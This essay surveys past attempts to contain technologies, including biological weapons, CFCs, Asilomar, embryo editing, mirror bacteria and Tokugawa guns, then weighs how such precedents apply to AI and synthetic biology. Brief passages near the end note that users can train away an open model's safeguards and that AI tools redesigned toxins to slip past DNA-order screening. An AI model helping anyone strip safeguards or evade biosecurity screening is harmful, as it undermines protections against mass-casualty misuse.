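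This cheating was on an enormous scale and lasted almost twenty years, yet negotiators have still not agreed on inspections. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft that would have introduced them, arguing that inspections would expose American biodefence work and companies' secrets without catching a determined cheat. Coe and Vaynman describe this conflict between transparency and security.

The record on the use of biological weapons looks much better. No state is known to have carried out a large biological attack since Japan did so in China during the Second World War. The worst recent attack in the United States, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory had sent them. The Biological Weapons Convention may have helped, since no government now openly claims a right to such weapons. But it did not stop the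 Soviet Union from making them, so fear of retaliation and the difficulty of controlling a disease after releasing it probably did more to prevent attacks. Neither would necessarily restrain a small group that did not care whom it killed.

### How the world gave up CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were in refrigerators, spray cans and foam all over the world when the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which at first aimed to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They soon tightened it to a complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones. Every country in the United Nations has joined, and they have eliminated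 nearly 99 per cent of the controlled substances. The ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

One reason for this success is that few companies made CFCs. The American firm DuPont produced about a quarter of the world's supply. These companies could also expect to sell the replacements. DuPont had largely stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when new regulation seemed unlikely, but said in 1986 that it could have some ready in about five years if there was a market for them, which a ban would create. Companies therefore developed substitutes partly because they expected regulation, and a government that waited for substitutes before regulating might have waited much longer.

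The protocol also barred members from buying controlled substances from countries outside it and, after a short period, from selling to them. A country that stayed out therefore lost suppliers and customers, whereas John von Neumann had argued that whoever breaks a ban gains an advantage. Poorer countries had a ten-year grace period, and a fund paid for by richer countries has since spent about $4 billion helping them change their factories.

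Some producers cheated. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, used in foam, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although its production was banned. Air-monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped scientists trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions had fallen again by 2019. Scientists could detect the violation from hundreds of kilometres away without entering a factory or learning military secrets, which weapons inspectors can seldom do.

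The phase-out of CFCs is the clearest of these examples of people giving up something they used every day, although they could keep refrigeration and only had to replace one group of chemicals used for it. Hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs in many products, do not damage the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate, so governments amended the protocol in 2016 to reduce those too.

### Asilomar

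In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria. Some of them worried that they might create a new disease or give bacteria a gene that causes cancer. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments until they understood the dangers better. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

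The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the risk. For riskier experiments they wanted sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. In 1976 the American government turned these ideas into strict rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as experiments produced no sign of the feared harm. By 1982 patients could buy human insulin made by bacteria.

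Asilomar is one of the best examples on record of Collingridge's corrigible decisions, because the scientists paused while stopping required little sacrifice and the rules were easy to loosen. It did not prevent recombinant DNA technology from spreading, but its organizers never meant it to. Conditions were unusually good because few laboratories could do the work, their leaders knew one another, and each could expect to lose only a few months. The organizers left biological warfare off the agenda, just as the Soviet programme was preparing to use the same methods.

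### Edited children

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child can pass on the change. It differs from editing a patient's cells, which doctors now do to treat sickle-cell disease. The scientist imprisoned in China, He Jiankui, tried to make the twins resistant to HIV. His work also led to the birth of a third edited child. None of the three needed the treatment, since doctors already had safe ways to prevent infection. He also did not exactly reproduce the natural mutation he was trying to copy.

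A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited the use of edited embryos to start a pregnancy, some with exceptions, and that none explicitly permitted it. China has since made this use a crime. In the United States, Congress prevents regulators from considering applications for trials. In 2019 a group of scientists that included two inventors of the editing method called for a temporary worldwide moratorium, and in May 2025 three organizations representing gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year one.

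These appeals face more commercial pressure than Berg's did. In autumn 2025 Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be safe, and said it would not proceed unless it was. Other start-ups had similar plans. By the end of that year nobody had publicly confirmed another birth from an edited embryo.

It is hard to know how much of this restraint is due to law. Editing an embryo can still cause unwanted changes elsewhere in its DNA or alter only some of its cells, so a careful doctor would refuse to do it even if it were legal. Parents who want to avoid a genetic disease can also usually test embryos and choose a healthy one. The bans will be harder to sustain if editing becomes safe and offers something that choosing among embryos cannot. Patients could then travel to a country that allowed it, and their own countries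 would struggle to object to the children who came home.

### Mirror life, before anyone can build it

Many of the molecules of life are either left- or right-handed, like gloves. In all known organisms, proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, while DNA uses right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, which recognize microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. Viruses and other natural enemies might not be able to attack it either. If it spread, it might be impossible to remove.

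The group recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to pay for attempts, unless new evidence showed the bacteria to be safe. Several members had worked in the field, including Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, who gave up her own work towards a mirror cell. The group estimated that building a mirror cell was at least a decade away, in the mid-2030s or later.

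Some scientists doubt the danger because a mirror bacterium could not digest much of the food that ordinary bacteria live on and might starve outside a laboratory. The group replied that some nutrients have no handedness and that the immune system's weakness is well enough understood to justify caution. Collingridge's advice on trial and error does not help here, because no one can settle the question by experiment without building the kind of organism the group wants to avoid.

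At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, the harder question was where research toward a mirror cell should stop. Chemists already make mirror versions of individual molecules, which could be valuable as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and hardly anyone wants to ban that work. Some researchers would draw the line well before a complete cell, for example at a mirror ribosome, which a cell would use to make proteins. Others say this would sacrifice useful chemistry to guard against a remote danger. The Board of Consultants faced much the same problem in 1946, when it looked for an early step to forbid.

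### Lasting controls and delays

| Case | Who has had it | Who has used it | Who has given it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Nine states now | The United States, in 1945 | South Africa; three former Soviet republics |
| Chemical weapons | Many states; eight declared stocks | Many states, mostly against people who could not retaliate | All eight declared possessors, though Syria kept some back |
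| Biological weapons | Several states, above all the Soviet Union | Japan in the Second World War; a few small attacks since | The United States in 1969; the Soviet Union only on paper |
| CFCs | The whole world | Nearly everyone, for decades | Nearly everyone |
| Recombinant DNA | The whole world | Laboratories and drug companies | No one, after a pause of seven months |
| Heritable genome editing | Many laboratories have the tools | One team, with three known children | Not applicable, since no country has adopted it |
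| Mirror bacteria | No one | No one | Some researchers have dropped plans |

Most of those who accepted the controls that have lasted gave up little that they badly wanted. CFC makers had other chemicals to sell, armies had better weapons than gas, and West Germany had American protection. Scarce material and inspections helped, but neither the gas treaty nor the germ treaty had a strong chokepoint, and one of them had no inspectors. Signing a treaty did not stop governments that badly wanted the weapon, such as those of North Korea and the Soviet Union.

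Agreement was also easier when the rule was clear. Scharre finds that complete bans have generally worked better than rules about how armies may use a weapon. New START set numerical limits, which suited the United States and Russia as rivals of similar strength. There is no obvious limit to set for China, whose arsenal of about 620 warheads is a fraction of the size of theirs.

Only the elimination of CFCs and the destruction of declared chemical weapons are close to complete, and both still need monitoring. The pause before Asilomar was meant to be temporary. The rules on heritable editing have held for a few years, but the technique was not ready for use during that time. Restraint on mirror life has so far required only a handful of researchers to give up their projects. Non-proliferation has lasted for more than half a century, but it too depends on governments continuing to prefer not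 to have nuclear weapons. Japan, for example, already has the reactors, the engineers and several tonnes of separated plutonium it could use to build them.

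## How far can past cases be trusted as evidence about present ones?

Mustafa Suleyman lists Tokugawa Japan among the attempts at containment that eventually failed. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of law and technology, lists it as a case of restraint, on the understanding that the shoguns banned firearms for 250 years. But historians who have read the village records say that guns remained common. Much of the evidence on whether societies can control a technology comes from stories like this one, so it matters how people choose them and whether they are true.

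### Maas's survey of restraint

*Paths Untaken* (Maas, Verfassungsblog, 2022) considers whether the world could delay or give up advanced AI if it turned out to be too dangerous. Sceptics expect competition between states and companies to make that impossible. Maas looked for technologies that had once seemed promising, or even inevitable, but that people had delayed, dropped or never built. In an online comment, he put the number at about 160 "candidate" cases. He rated each for the strength of the restraint and how well it would transfer to AI, but called the ratings subjective and said many cases needed much more investigation. The essay does not explain how he searched, so it is hard to tell what kinds of cases he would have missed.

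The table gives some of the reasons he found.

| Reason for delay or abandonment | Maas's example |
|---|---|
| Nobody saw the opportunity | The flying shuttle, which appeared in 1733 after some five thousand years of weaving |
| Doubts about the law | Mechanized sawmills in England, which many people wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed |
| Taste | Electric cars in the United States, which lost buyers to petrol cars that seemed more masculine |
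| Government policy | Firearms in Tokugawa Japan |
| Infighting among officials | India's nuclear weapons programme; early Soviet intercontinental missiles |
| Earlier investment in something else | Neural networks, because early funding and hardware favoured other kinds of AI |
| Concern about risk, or a treaty | Nuclear-powered cruise missiles; American weather control in the Vietnam War |

Some of these cases are not restraint in any ordinary sense. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for five thousand years because nobody had thought of it. The sawmills are more interesting, because investors avoided them for centuries out of fear of a law that did not exist. Maas also says that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they "undertook or considered", but that total includes governments that only considered one.

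Maas thinks the record of restraint is better than one would expect if states and companies simply pursued their interests, and often better than people expected at the time. But single actors found it easier to hold back when a technology would take a long time to develop, might not succeed, and gave them nothing to sell in the meantime, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the technology. Maas finds these conditions weaker or absent for AI. He treats restraint as a backup strategy and says its history is not a blueprint.

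### A stricter definition

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, covers only cases in which someone could expect to gain a lot from a technology but declined it because it would harm other people. This excludes an army that gives up poison gas because the wind might blow it back onto its own troops. The researchers look for cases by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then choose promising ones and record how much value the actor gave up and why.

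AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated:

- Geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate. By the middle of the century, countries could be forgoing benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, because scientists and environmental groups have opposed the experiments that would have to come first.
- Nuclear power. Some countries have given up $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. Local protests grew into national movements, and accidents strengthened them.
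- Vaccine trials in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers. During the COVID-19 pandemic, doing without them cost $1 trillion to $10 trillion and between 100,000 and a million lives.

The estimates are very rough, since each range spans a factor of ten. They also measure what society lost, which may differ greatly from what the decision-maker gave up. AI Impacts blames the shortage of vaccine trials on the incentives of ethics boards, which people condemn for harm in a trial they approved but not for deaths caused by delay. A board that refuses a trial gives up none of the trillions, so it has not resisted a temptation as AI Impacts uses the term. Most of the benefit of geoengineering lies in the future, and governments have not yet felt the full temptation.

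Nuclear power fits the definition best. Germany decided in 2011 to close its reactors, and it shut the last three in April 2023, although they still worked and the country had just lost most of its Russian gas. The fit is imperfect because voters who feared an accident near their homes were partly protecting themselves.

AI Impacts also lists many cases it has not investigated, including airships, fracking, recreational drugs and dietary rules. A longer list is more likely to include technologies that nobody wanted much.

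### Restraint or a bad product?

In a comment on Maas's essay, Gietelink Oldenziel called the electric car a "particularly suspicious example". He thought it far more likely that petrol cars won because batteries were too weak than because buyers saw petrol cars as masculine. He pointed out that the energy a battery can store for its size or weight grew about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. Prices also support his view, since an electric roadster cost about $1,750 in 1912 and a petrol car about $650.

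Another reader replied that the technical and cultural causes are hard to separate. People thought of electric cars as feminine partly because the cars had a short range and needed no hand crank, and if buyers had cared more about exhaust fumes, investors might have spent more on batteries. That is possible, but the case still isn't an example of restraint. Nobody gave up the electric car to prevent a harm, and the gasoline cars that replaced it put lead into the air.

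Maas had anticipated the general objection and thought that the reverse is often true. Once people have dropped a technology, others assume that it could never have worked, and so mistake a decision to hold back for sound engineering judgement. He accepts that actors sometimes stopped because they thought, rightly or wrongly, that a technology was impractical. He attributes other cases to political instability or quarrels between institutions, and finds real concern about risk, treaties or public opinion in only a few.

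The cases can reasonably be sorted by what the decision-makers believed at the time. If they thought they were giving up something that would work and be worthwhile, they showed restraint, even if they were wrong. Germany passes this test because its reactors were already producing electricity. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, probably fails it. In the early 1990s it ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think", another of Maas's examples, and moved the money to more practical computing, which suggests that it was disappointed with the results. Richard Nixon's decision to end the American biological weapons programme falls in between, since only some of his advisers' reasons concerned whether the weapons worked.

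### Guns, printing and crossbows

Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, told the best-known story of restraint in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). He argued that the Japanese, who had fought their civil wars with large numbers of guns, stopped using them after 1637 and returned to the sword for more than two centuries. The Nippon Foundation has published a text that recommends this "historical experiment" as a model for controlling nuclear weapons.

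Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, explains that Japanese historians have rejected Perrin's account since the 1980s. In 1588 the ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered peasants to hand over their weapons, including guns, but in practice officials were mainly concerned with who could carry swords, which marked a man as a warrior. In the main parts of one domain, Kumamoto, peasants had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In Matsumoto in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 guns and warriors had 200. The 955 households on Shiiba mountain owned 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. Enomoto says that scholars outside Japan, including the American historian David Howell, have also refuted Perrin, but that writers for and against gun control still repeat his story.

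Perrin was wrong about ownership, but the supply of new guns did fall sharply in the eighteenth century. According to lupusyonderboy's *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, 32 years of that supply would not have armed the 10,000 gunners who won the battle of Nagashino in 1575. Villagers used their guns to kill or frighten animals that damaged crops, and for most of the period they did not use them against one another, even in protests. That began to change in the 1840s, as people grew afraid of masterless samurai and other armed strangers. Japan is therefore poor evidence that a society can get rid of a weapon, but better evidence that people can keep one for generations and rarely use it for violence. Peace at home and the absence of a foreign enemy may explain this restraint as well as any regulation does.

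Nobody has produced either of the decrees that supposedly banned Ottoman printing. Sultan Bayezid II is usually said to have banned it on pain of death in the 1480s, and his son Selim I to have renewed the ban in 1515. Kathryn Schwartz's *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017) traces the story to European writers such as the French traveller André Thevet, who published his version about a century after the supposed first ban. Jewish printers were at work in Istanbul by the 1490s, and Armenian and Greek printers followed.

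The delay was real, since no Muslim opened a press for books in Turkish until the 1720s, when Ibrahim Müteferrika obtained the sultan's permission. But he printed only 17 titles and died with a large stock of unsold copies, which suggests that readers were content with what scribes produced. Schwartz's work is a reason not to infer a ban from slow adoption. It does not show that rulers had no influence, since Müteferrika thought it wise to ask for permission.

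In 1139 the Second Lateran Council, a meeting of church leaders in Rome, forbade the use of crossbows against Christians. People often attribute the ban to nobles' resentment of a weapon with which a commoner could kill a knight, but the decree doesn't mention this, and it covers ordinary archers too. H. J. Schroeder, who translated the council's decrees in 1937, thought the ban was aimed at shooting contests. Whatever the bishops meant, Christian kings went on hiring crossbowmen, and a crossbow bolt killed Richard I of England in 1199.

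The council failed to limit how armies used a weapon. It did not try to stop the weapon's spread, so the case offers little evidence about whether that can be done. The failure does fit a wider pattern. According to a summary by CNAS (2022), a Washington research institute, the legal scholar Sean Watts found that weapons are hard to regulate when they are effective enough to give an army dominance. He found no such pattern for new weapons, since states have tried to regulate some and refused to regulate others.

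### What leaves a trace

Even an accurate list of past cases can mislead, because some outcomes leave more evidence than others. If people stop a technology early, the only trace may be a memo in an archive, but when control fails, everyone can see the result. Maas mentions Edward Teller's plans for a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. It was never built, so it is much less famous than the weapons that were.

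Past cases can mislead when technologies that were stopped early left fewer records than those that escaped. Suppose inventors propose 100 dangerous technologies, all of which would work. People stop 40 of them early and lose control of the other 60. If historians later find records of only 4 of the stopped technologies but 54 of the escaped ones, they would conclude that control succeeds in 4 cases out of 58, or about 7 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 40 per cent.

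The estimate can also be too high. Suppose inventors also proposed many technologies that sounded dangerous but would never have worked, and that 20 of these left records that look like restraint. A researcher who can't tell the difference will count 24 successes in 78 cases, or 31 per cent. That is closer to the truth, but only by luck, because 40 such records would have raised the estimate to 45 per cent. Studying what the 24 supposed successes have in common would also mislead the researcher, because it would mostly explain why the 20 technologies didn't work.

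Maas suspects that his list of 160 cases is too short, because many others may have gone undocumented. He may be right, but the list includes only cases of restraint, so it cannot be used to estimate how often restraint succeeds. The 160 cases could be most of the dangerous technologies ever proposed or a tiny fraction of them.

Failures of control can be hidden too. In 1985, most observers would have listed the Soviet Union as a country that had given up biological weapons, when it was running the largest such programme in history. Maas also refers to the "anthropic shadow", the idea that people can study only histories in which they survived. A failure of control that killed everyone would leave no one to record it, so the absence of one from the record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

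Collections of recent cases can also miss those that drew little attention. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) examines why developers abandon AI systems. Its cases come partly from a public repository of AI incidents, which the researchers searched for words such as "scrapped", "halted" and "withdrawal". They left out systems that developers only updated or later brought back. Such a repository mainly records systems that have already caused trouble in public, so it will usually miss one that a company quietly dropped at the planning stage. The researchers also surveyed people who build AI systems, which should uncover some of the quieter decisions if people remember them and are willing to talk.

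A better design is to choose the technologies before looking at what happened to them. Vaynman and Volpe did this in their study of arms control, which included technologies that states had never agreed to limit. But their list includes only technologies that somebody developed, so it still leaves out those that people stopped at the beginning.

### Forty-three works on the nuclear analogy

Writers on AI policy have studied the history of nuclear technology more closely than most other precedents. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use it. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that combined nuclear terms with "artificial intelligence", and followed up their references. To be included, a work had to be mainly about AI, engage seriously with a nuclear case or theory, and make recommendations. She sorted the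 results into four problem areas:

- The early development of a technology. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that ideas would leak even from a very secure AI project. Rivals would be close behind, so researchers should not postpone safety work until the last moment.
- International security and strategy. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction, suggesting that states could deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage the attempt.
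- International institutions and agreements. Many works discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, usually with reservations. Mauricio Baker argued from the record of arms control that inspectors might manage to verify an AI treaty if they concentrated on chips.
- Safety regulation within a country. Several authors look to the rules for nuclear power stations, under which an operator has to show in advance that the risk is below a set limit.

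Critics object that nuclear weapons and AI are too different for comparisons between them to help, mainly because AI is software with uses throughout the economy and private companies lead its development. Hatz accepts the differences but thinks the critics misunderstand why most authors make these comparisons. They use nuclear history as a source of concepts, as a warning about what fails, and as proof that people once took much bolder proposals seriously, and few of them want to copy a nuclear institution. She argues that these uses don't require the two technologies to be closely alike, and that finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself useful.

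Hatz's rules for including works probably favoured this conclusion. An author who thinks nuclear history has nothing to offer AI policy is unlikely to analyse a nuclear case in detail and then base recommendations on it. Hatz discusses such critics, but most of the works she counts are by people who had already decided the comparison was worth making.

The argument for using past cases is most convincing when they supply concepts. Eoghan Stafford and colleagues built a model that combines the nuclear arms race with features of a patent race, and found that spending on safety can increase the danger if it encourages competitors to release less mature systems sooner. That result depends on the model's assumptions rather than on how the Cold War turned out.

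To serve as a warning, a past case must resemble the present one more closely than Hatz suggests. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it would have preserved American dominance, and that rivals will reject AI proposals that would also preserve it. The prediction about rivals follows only if the cause of the failure in 1946 is also present now. The lesson that an AI version of the atomic energy agency would struggle, because software is hard to count, rests mostly on facts about software, though we know from history that the agency depends on counting things.

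Using history to encourage bolder proposals has a different weakness, which is that one episode can support very different advice and so can't do much to settle which advice is right. Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues revived the idea of international control from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, on which Baruch based his plan. The same negotiations have thus been used to warn against one kind of ambitious proposal and to encourage another, and both readings may be fair.

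### One episode is one observation

Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, whose history of those negotiations is among the 43 works, warn that their case is a sample of one. They found several causes for the failure of international control, including distrust between the two governments, excessive secrecy, and the fact that only one side had the bomb. Each of these three could have been present or absent, which gives eight possible combinations. Only the combination with all three occurred, so the case cannot show whether removing the secrecy alone would have made any difference.

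Comparing two cases helps explain their outcomes only if they differ in few respects. Boudreaux and colleagues compare the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and argue that the treaty became possible because the superpowers were by then vulnerable to each other's weapons and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. That is plausible, but the treaty also came more than twenty years after the plan, after Stalin's death, and it let the countries that already had bombs keep them. Any of these differences might explain its success.

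Leung (2019), in *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, argued that the politics of general-purpose technologies with strategic value follow a distinct pattern that can be used to predict the politics of AI. But there are few past cases to test such a prediction against. Suleyman counts only 24 general-purpose technologies in all of history before the present wave, and many of them spread long before there were modern states to compete over them.

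The choice of precedent also affects the lesson. AI Safety Fundamentals reprints the case for comparing AI with the early nuclear years: the science was complex and moving fast, nations were competing, and many leading figures believed that humanity's survival was at stake. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) notes that Verity Harding's book on AI policy draws instead on the space race, in vitro fertilization and the internet, while Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson survey a thousand years of technology but concentrate on the industrial revolution and after. Someone who studies in vitro fertilization in Britain will find a national regulator that licenses clinics, while someone who studies the bomb will find treaties and inspectors. Even within the nuclear comparison, Hatz notices that early works tended to look at the 1940s, while more recent ones often look at later treaties and safety rules. She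 suggests that the most relevant precedent may change faster than researchers can study it.

A historian who says that a policy worked or failed also has to judge what would have happened without it. *Counterfactual History and the History of Technology*, published in Technology's Stories, argues that historians of technology cannot avoid such judgements, because ignoring the alternatives amounts to endorsing what happened. The judgement is easier when the people involved left a record of their reasons, as Saddam Hussein and his officials did in the recordings of their meetings about inspectors. Such records can support a claim about causes even from a single case.

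One case can also refute a claim that something never happens. Even if the lists are biased, companies and governments gave up CFCs after they had come into use worldwide, which refutes the claim that nobody ever abandons a technology in general use. The Baruch Plan likewise refutes the claim that a government with a monopoly on the bomb would never offer to give it up. But because the offer failed, the plan can't show whether such a government would have gone through with it.

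## Which difficulties of containing AI and synthetic biology are new?

AI is unlike the atomic bomb, as critics of the nuclear analogy say, but it can still resemble other technologies. Zaidi and Dafoe listed seven differences between AI and the bomb. For each difference, the last column of this table adds an older case that resembles AI in that respect.

| Difference | Nuclear technology in the 1940s | AI | Older case like AI |
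|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | States | Mainly private companies | CFCs |
| Secrecy | Very high, though the basic science was known | Low, with open international research | Recombinant DNA |
| Economic use | Uncertain, at a few sites | Wide, with lower barriers to entry | Computers |
| Visibility of the danger | Easy to grasp | Subtle and dependent on theory | Lead in petrol |
| Preventing accidents | Easier, because bombs and reactors do not adapt | Harder | Released organisms |
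| Verification | Easier, because other countries can detect bomb tests | Harder | Biological weapons |
| Strategic value | Levels off once a country can retaliate after any attack | No obvious limit | Industrial strength |

Each of the seven difficulties has some precedent, but no earlier technology seems to have had them all. The combination matters because past successes in containment relied on advantages that AI lacks. Scientists could detect banned CFCs in the air, makers of nuclear bombs needed a material that inspectors could weigh, and few laboratories could do the work that biologists paused before Asilomar.

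Zaidi and Dafoe add four differences in the historical setting. The negotiators of 1946 had just lived through a catastrophic war and had seen the bomb destroy two cities. They represented powers that had incompatible economic systems and knew little about each other. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that today's great powers have less sharply opposed interests, but this is harder to believe after several years of American restrictions on selling chips to China.

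### Four years and four months

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. Since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it, while the developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that AI spreads twelve times as fast as the bomb did.

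The Soviet figure is the time one government took to build a bomb that another had already built, and further American progress did not undo that achievement. Epoch's figure compares scores on an index of many tests, and the leaders keep improving, so a developer four months behind may never catch up. If AI becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability, open models will reach that level four months after the leading models. But open models may never pose the danger if it comes from being ahead of everyone else.

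The lag does not predict when open models will match today's best closed ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates a similar figure by finding, for each open model, when a closed model first scored as high. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 points on another index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already scored 60. The lag also depends on the test used. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about assembling IKEA furniture.

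In one respect, the comparison understates how quickly AI spreads. In 1949 one more government got the bomb, whereas anyone with the right hardware can use an open-weight model the day it is released. A closer counterpart to the Soviet delay is the time a rival country would need to catch up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That is about an eighth of the Soviet delay, but Chinese companies were already near the frontier, while the Soviet Union had only a small bomb programme in 1945.

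Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap between open and closed models has widened slightly since October 2025. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months.

Economists have measured the spread of technologies over a much longer period. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them on average 45 years after their invention, and newer ones sooner. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the work to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, and found that the average lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 for those invented after 2000. Part of this fall may be an artefact, since technologies invented after 2000 have existed for only about 25 years, and longer lags cannot yet have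 been observed. But the trend began before the internet. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) found that countries' levels of use have converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones.

These studies distinguish when a technology arrives in a country from how heavily people use it. Fink and colleagues find that developing economies still use technologies only about half as intensively as rich ones do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a similar distinction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to take decades to transform most work, because organizations must change before they can make much use of it, as factories did with electricity. They cite a survey from August 2024 in which about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI,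 but it assisted with at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

Slow growth in the average use of AI is reassuring about jobs but much less so about misuse, because a single early user may be enough to cause a disaster. For containment, how soon a technology arrives matters more than how quickly average use grows, and AI arrives faster than earlier technologies did. This speed is new only in degree, since it continues a trend at least a century old.

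### Copying a model and copying a virus

Once a developer has published a model's parameters, nobody can recall them, and users can train away the model's safeguards. Encryption software was just as hard to recall in the 1990s, but a program like Phil Zimmermann's did only one job. A model can help with thousands of tasks and contains most of what an expensive training run produced, so people can now easily copy something far more valuable. The largest open models still need several costly chips to run, though smaller ones work on an ordinary computer.

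Synthetic biology has made guarding the last samples of a virus a less secure way to contain it, because scientists can now build some viruses from genetic sequences that anyone can download. After the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, laboratories destroyed or handed over their samples until only two, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially held the virus. By the mid-1990s, scientists had published its genetic sequence. In 2002, researchers in New York reported that they had built a poliovirus from DNA they ordered by mail. A Canadian team later rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, for about $100,000.

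Organisms have always copied themselves, as Thomas Austin's rabbits did. But until this century, anyone who wanted a particular virus had to get a sample. People can now start from a genetic sequence instead. This is a new kind of difficulty, because it bypasses the controls on samples that had worked for smallpox. A sequence is still harder to use than an AI model file, because someone with laboratory skill has to turn it into a working virus. Synthetic biology may also produce organisms with no natural counterpart, such as mirror bacteria, but nobody has made one yet.

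Companies that make DNA to order partly replace the lost chokepoint, since many of them check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that the checking software missed many of them. After its makers corrected it, the software still missed a few per cent. This control works, but unlike a lock on a freezer, it needs continual updating.

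### Are chips the new uranium?

Like plutonium and enriched uranium, the most advanced chips come from only a few producers, and a leading AI developer needs thousands of these chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, names TSMC, Intel, SMIC and Samsung as examples. The producers' plants and the largest data centres are easy to find.

The comparison is much weaker after a developer has trained a model. Each additional bomb needs more plutonium, but an additional copy of a model needs only enough chips to run it. Physics also limits how little plutonium a bomb can contain, whereas programmers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5, released the previous August. Epoch estimates that training Kimi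 took about a tenth as much computation as training GPT-5, though it calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative.

Research needs even fewer chips. Scher cites a study of the improved methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had made about half of these improvements with less computing power than eight of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips provide. No known method could reliably find every group of chips that small. But Scher adds that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to improve on the most advanced models eventually need more chips, which are easier to detect.

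Chips have two advantages over uranium as a means of control. They become outdated within a few years, so a country cut off from new supplies falls further behind, while plutonium stays usable for decades. Engineers could also build controls into the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that would limit the size of a training run or work only under a licence. This would be a new kind of control, impossible with uranium, and it would make containment easier, though according to the paper such hardware is not yet ready for use.

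The United States has limited China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. At first, these limits followed a similar pattern to the supercomputer controls. The first rules covered only chips that both calculated and exchanged data fast, so Nvidia sold China versions that exchanged data more slowly. A year later the government extended the rules to those versions. It then began to loosen the limits. In 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to meet the new rules, but allowed them again within months. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for the much stronger H200 case by case.

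Perhaps few of these chips are reaching China legally. In its August 2026 sales forecast, Nvidia assumed no revenue from Chinese data centres, which could reflect American licensing, Beijing's wish to rely on Chinese chips, or both. Smugglers have met some of the demand. CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated that they brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, although its estimates ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

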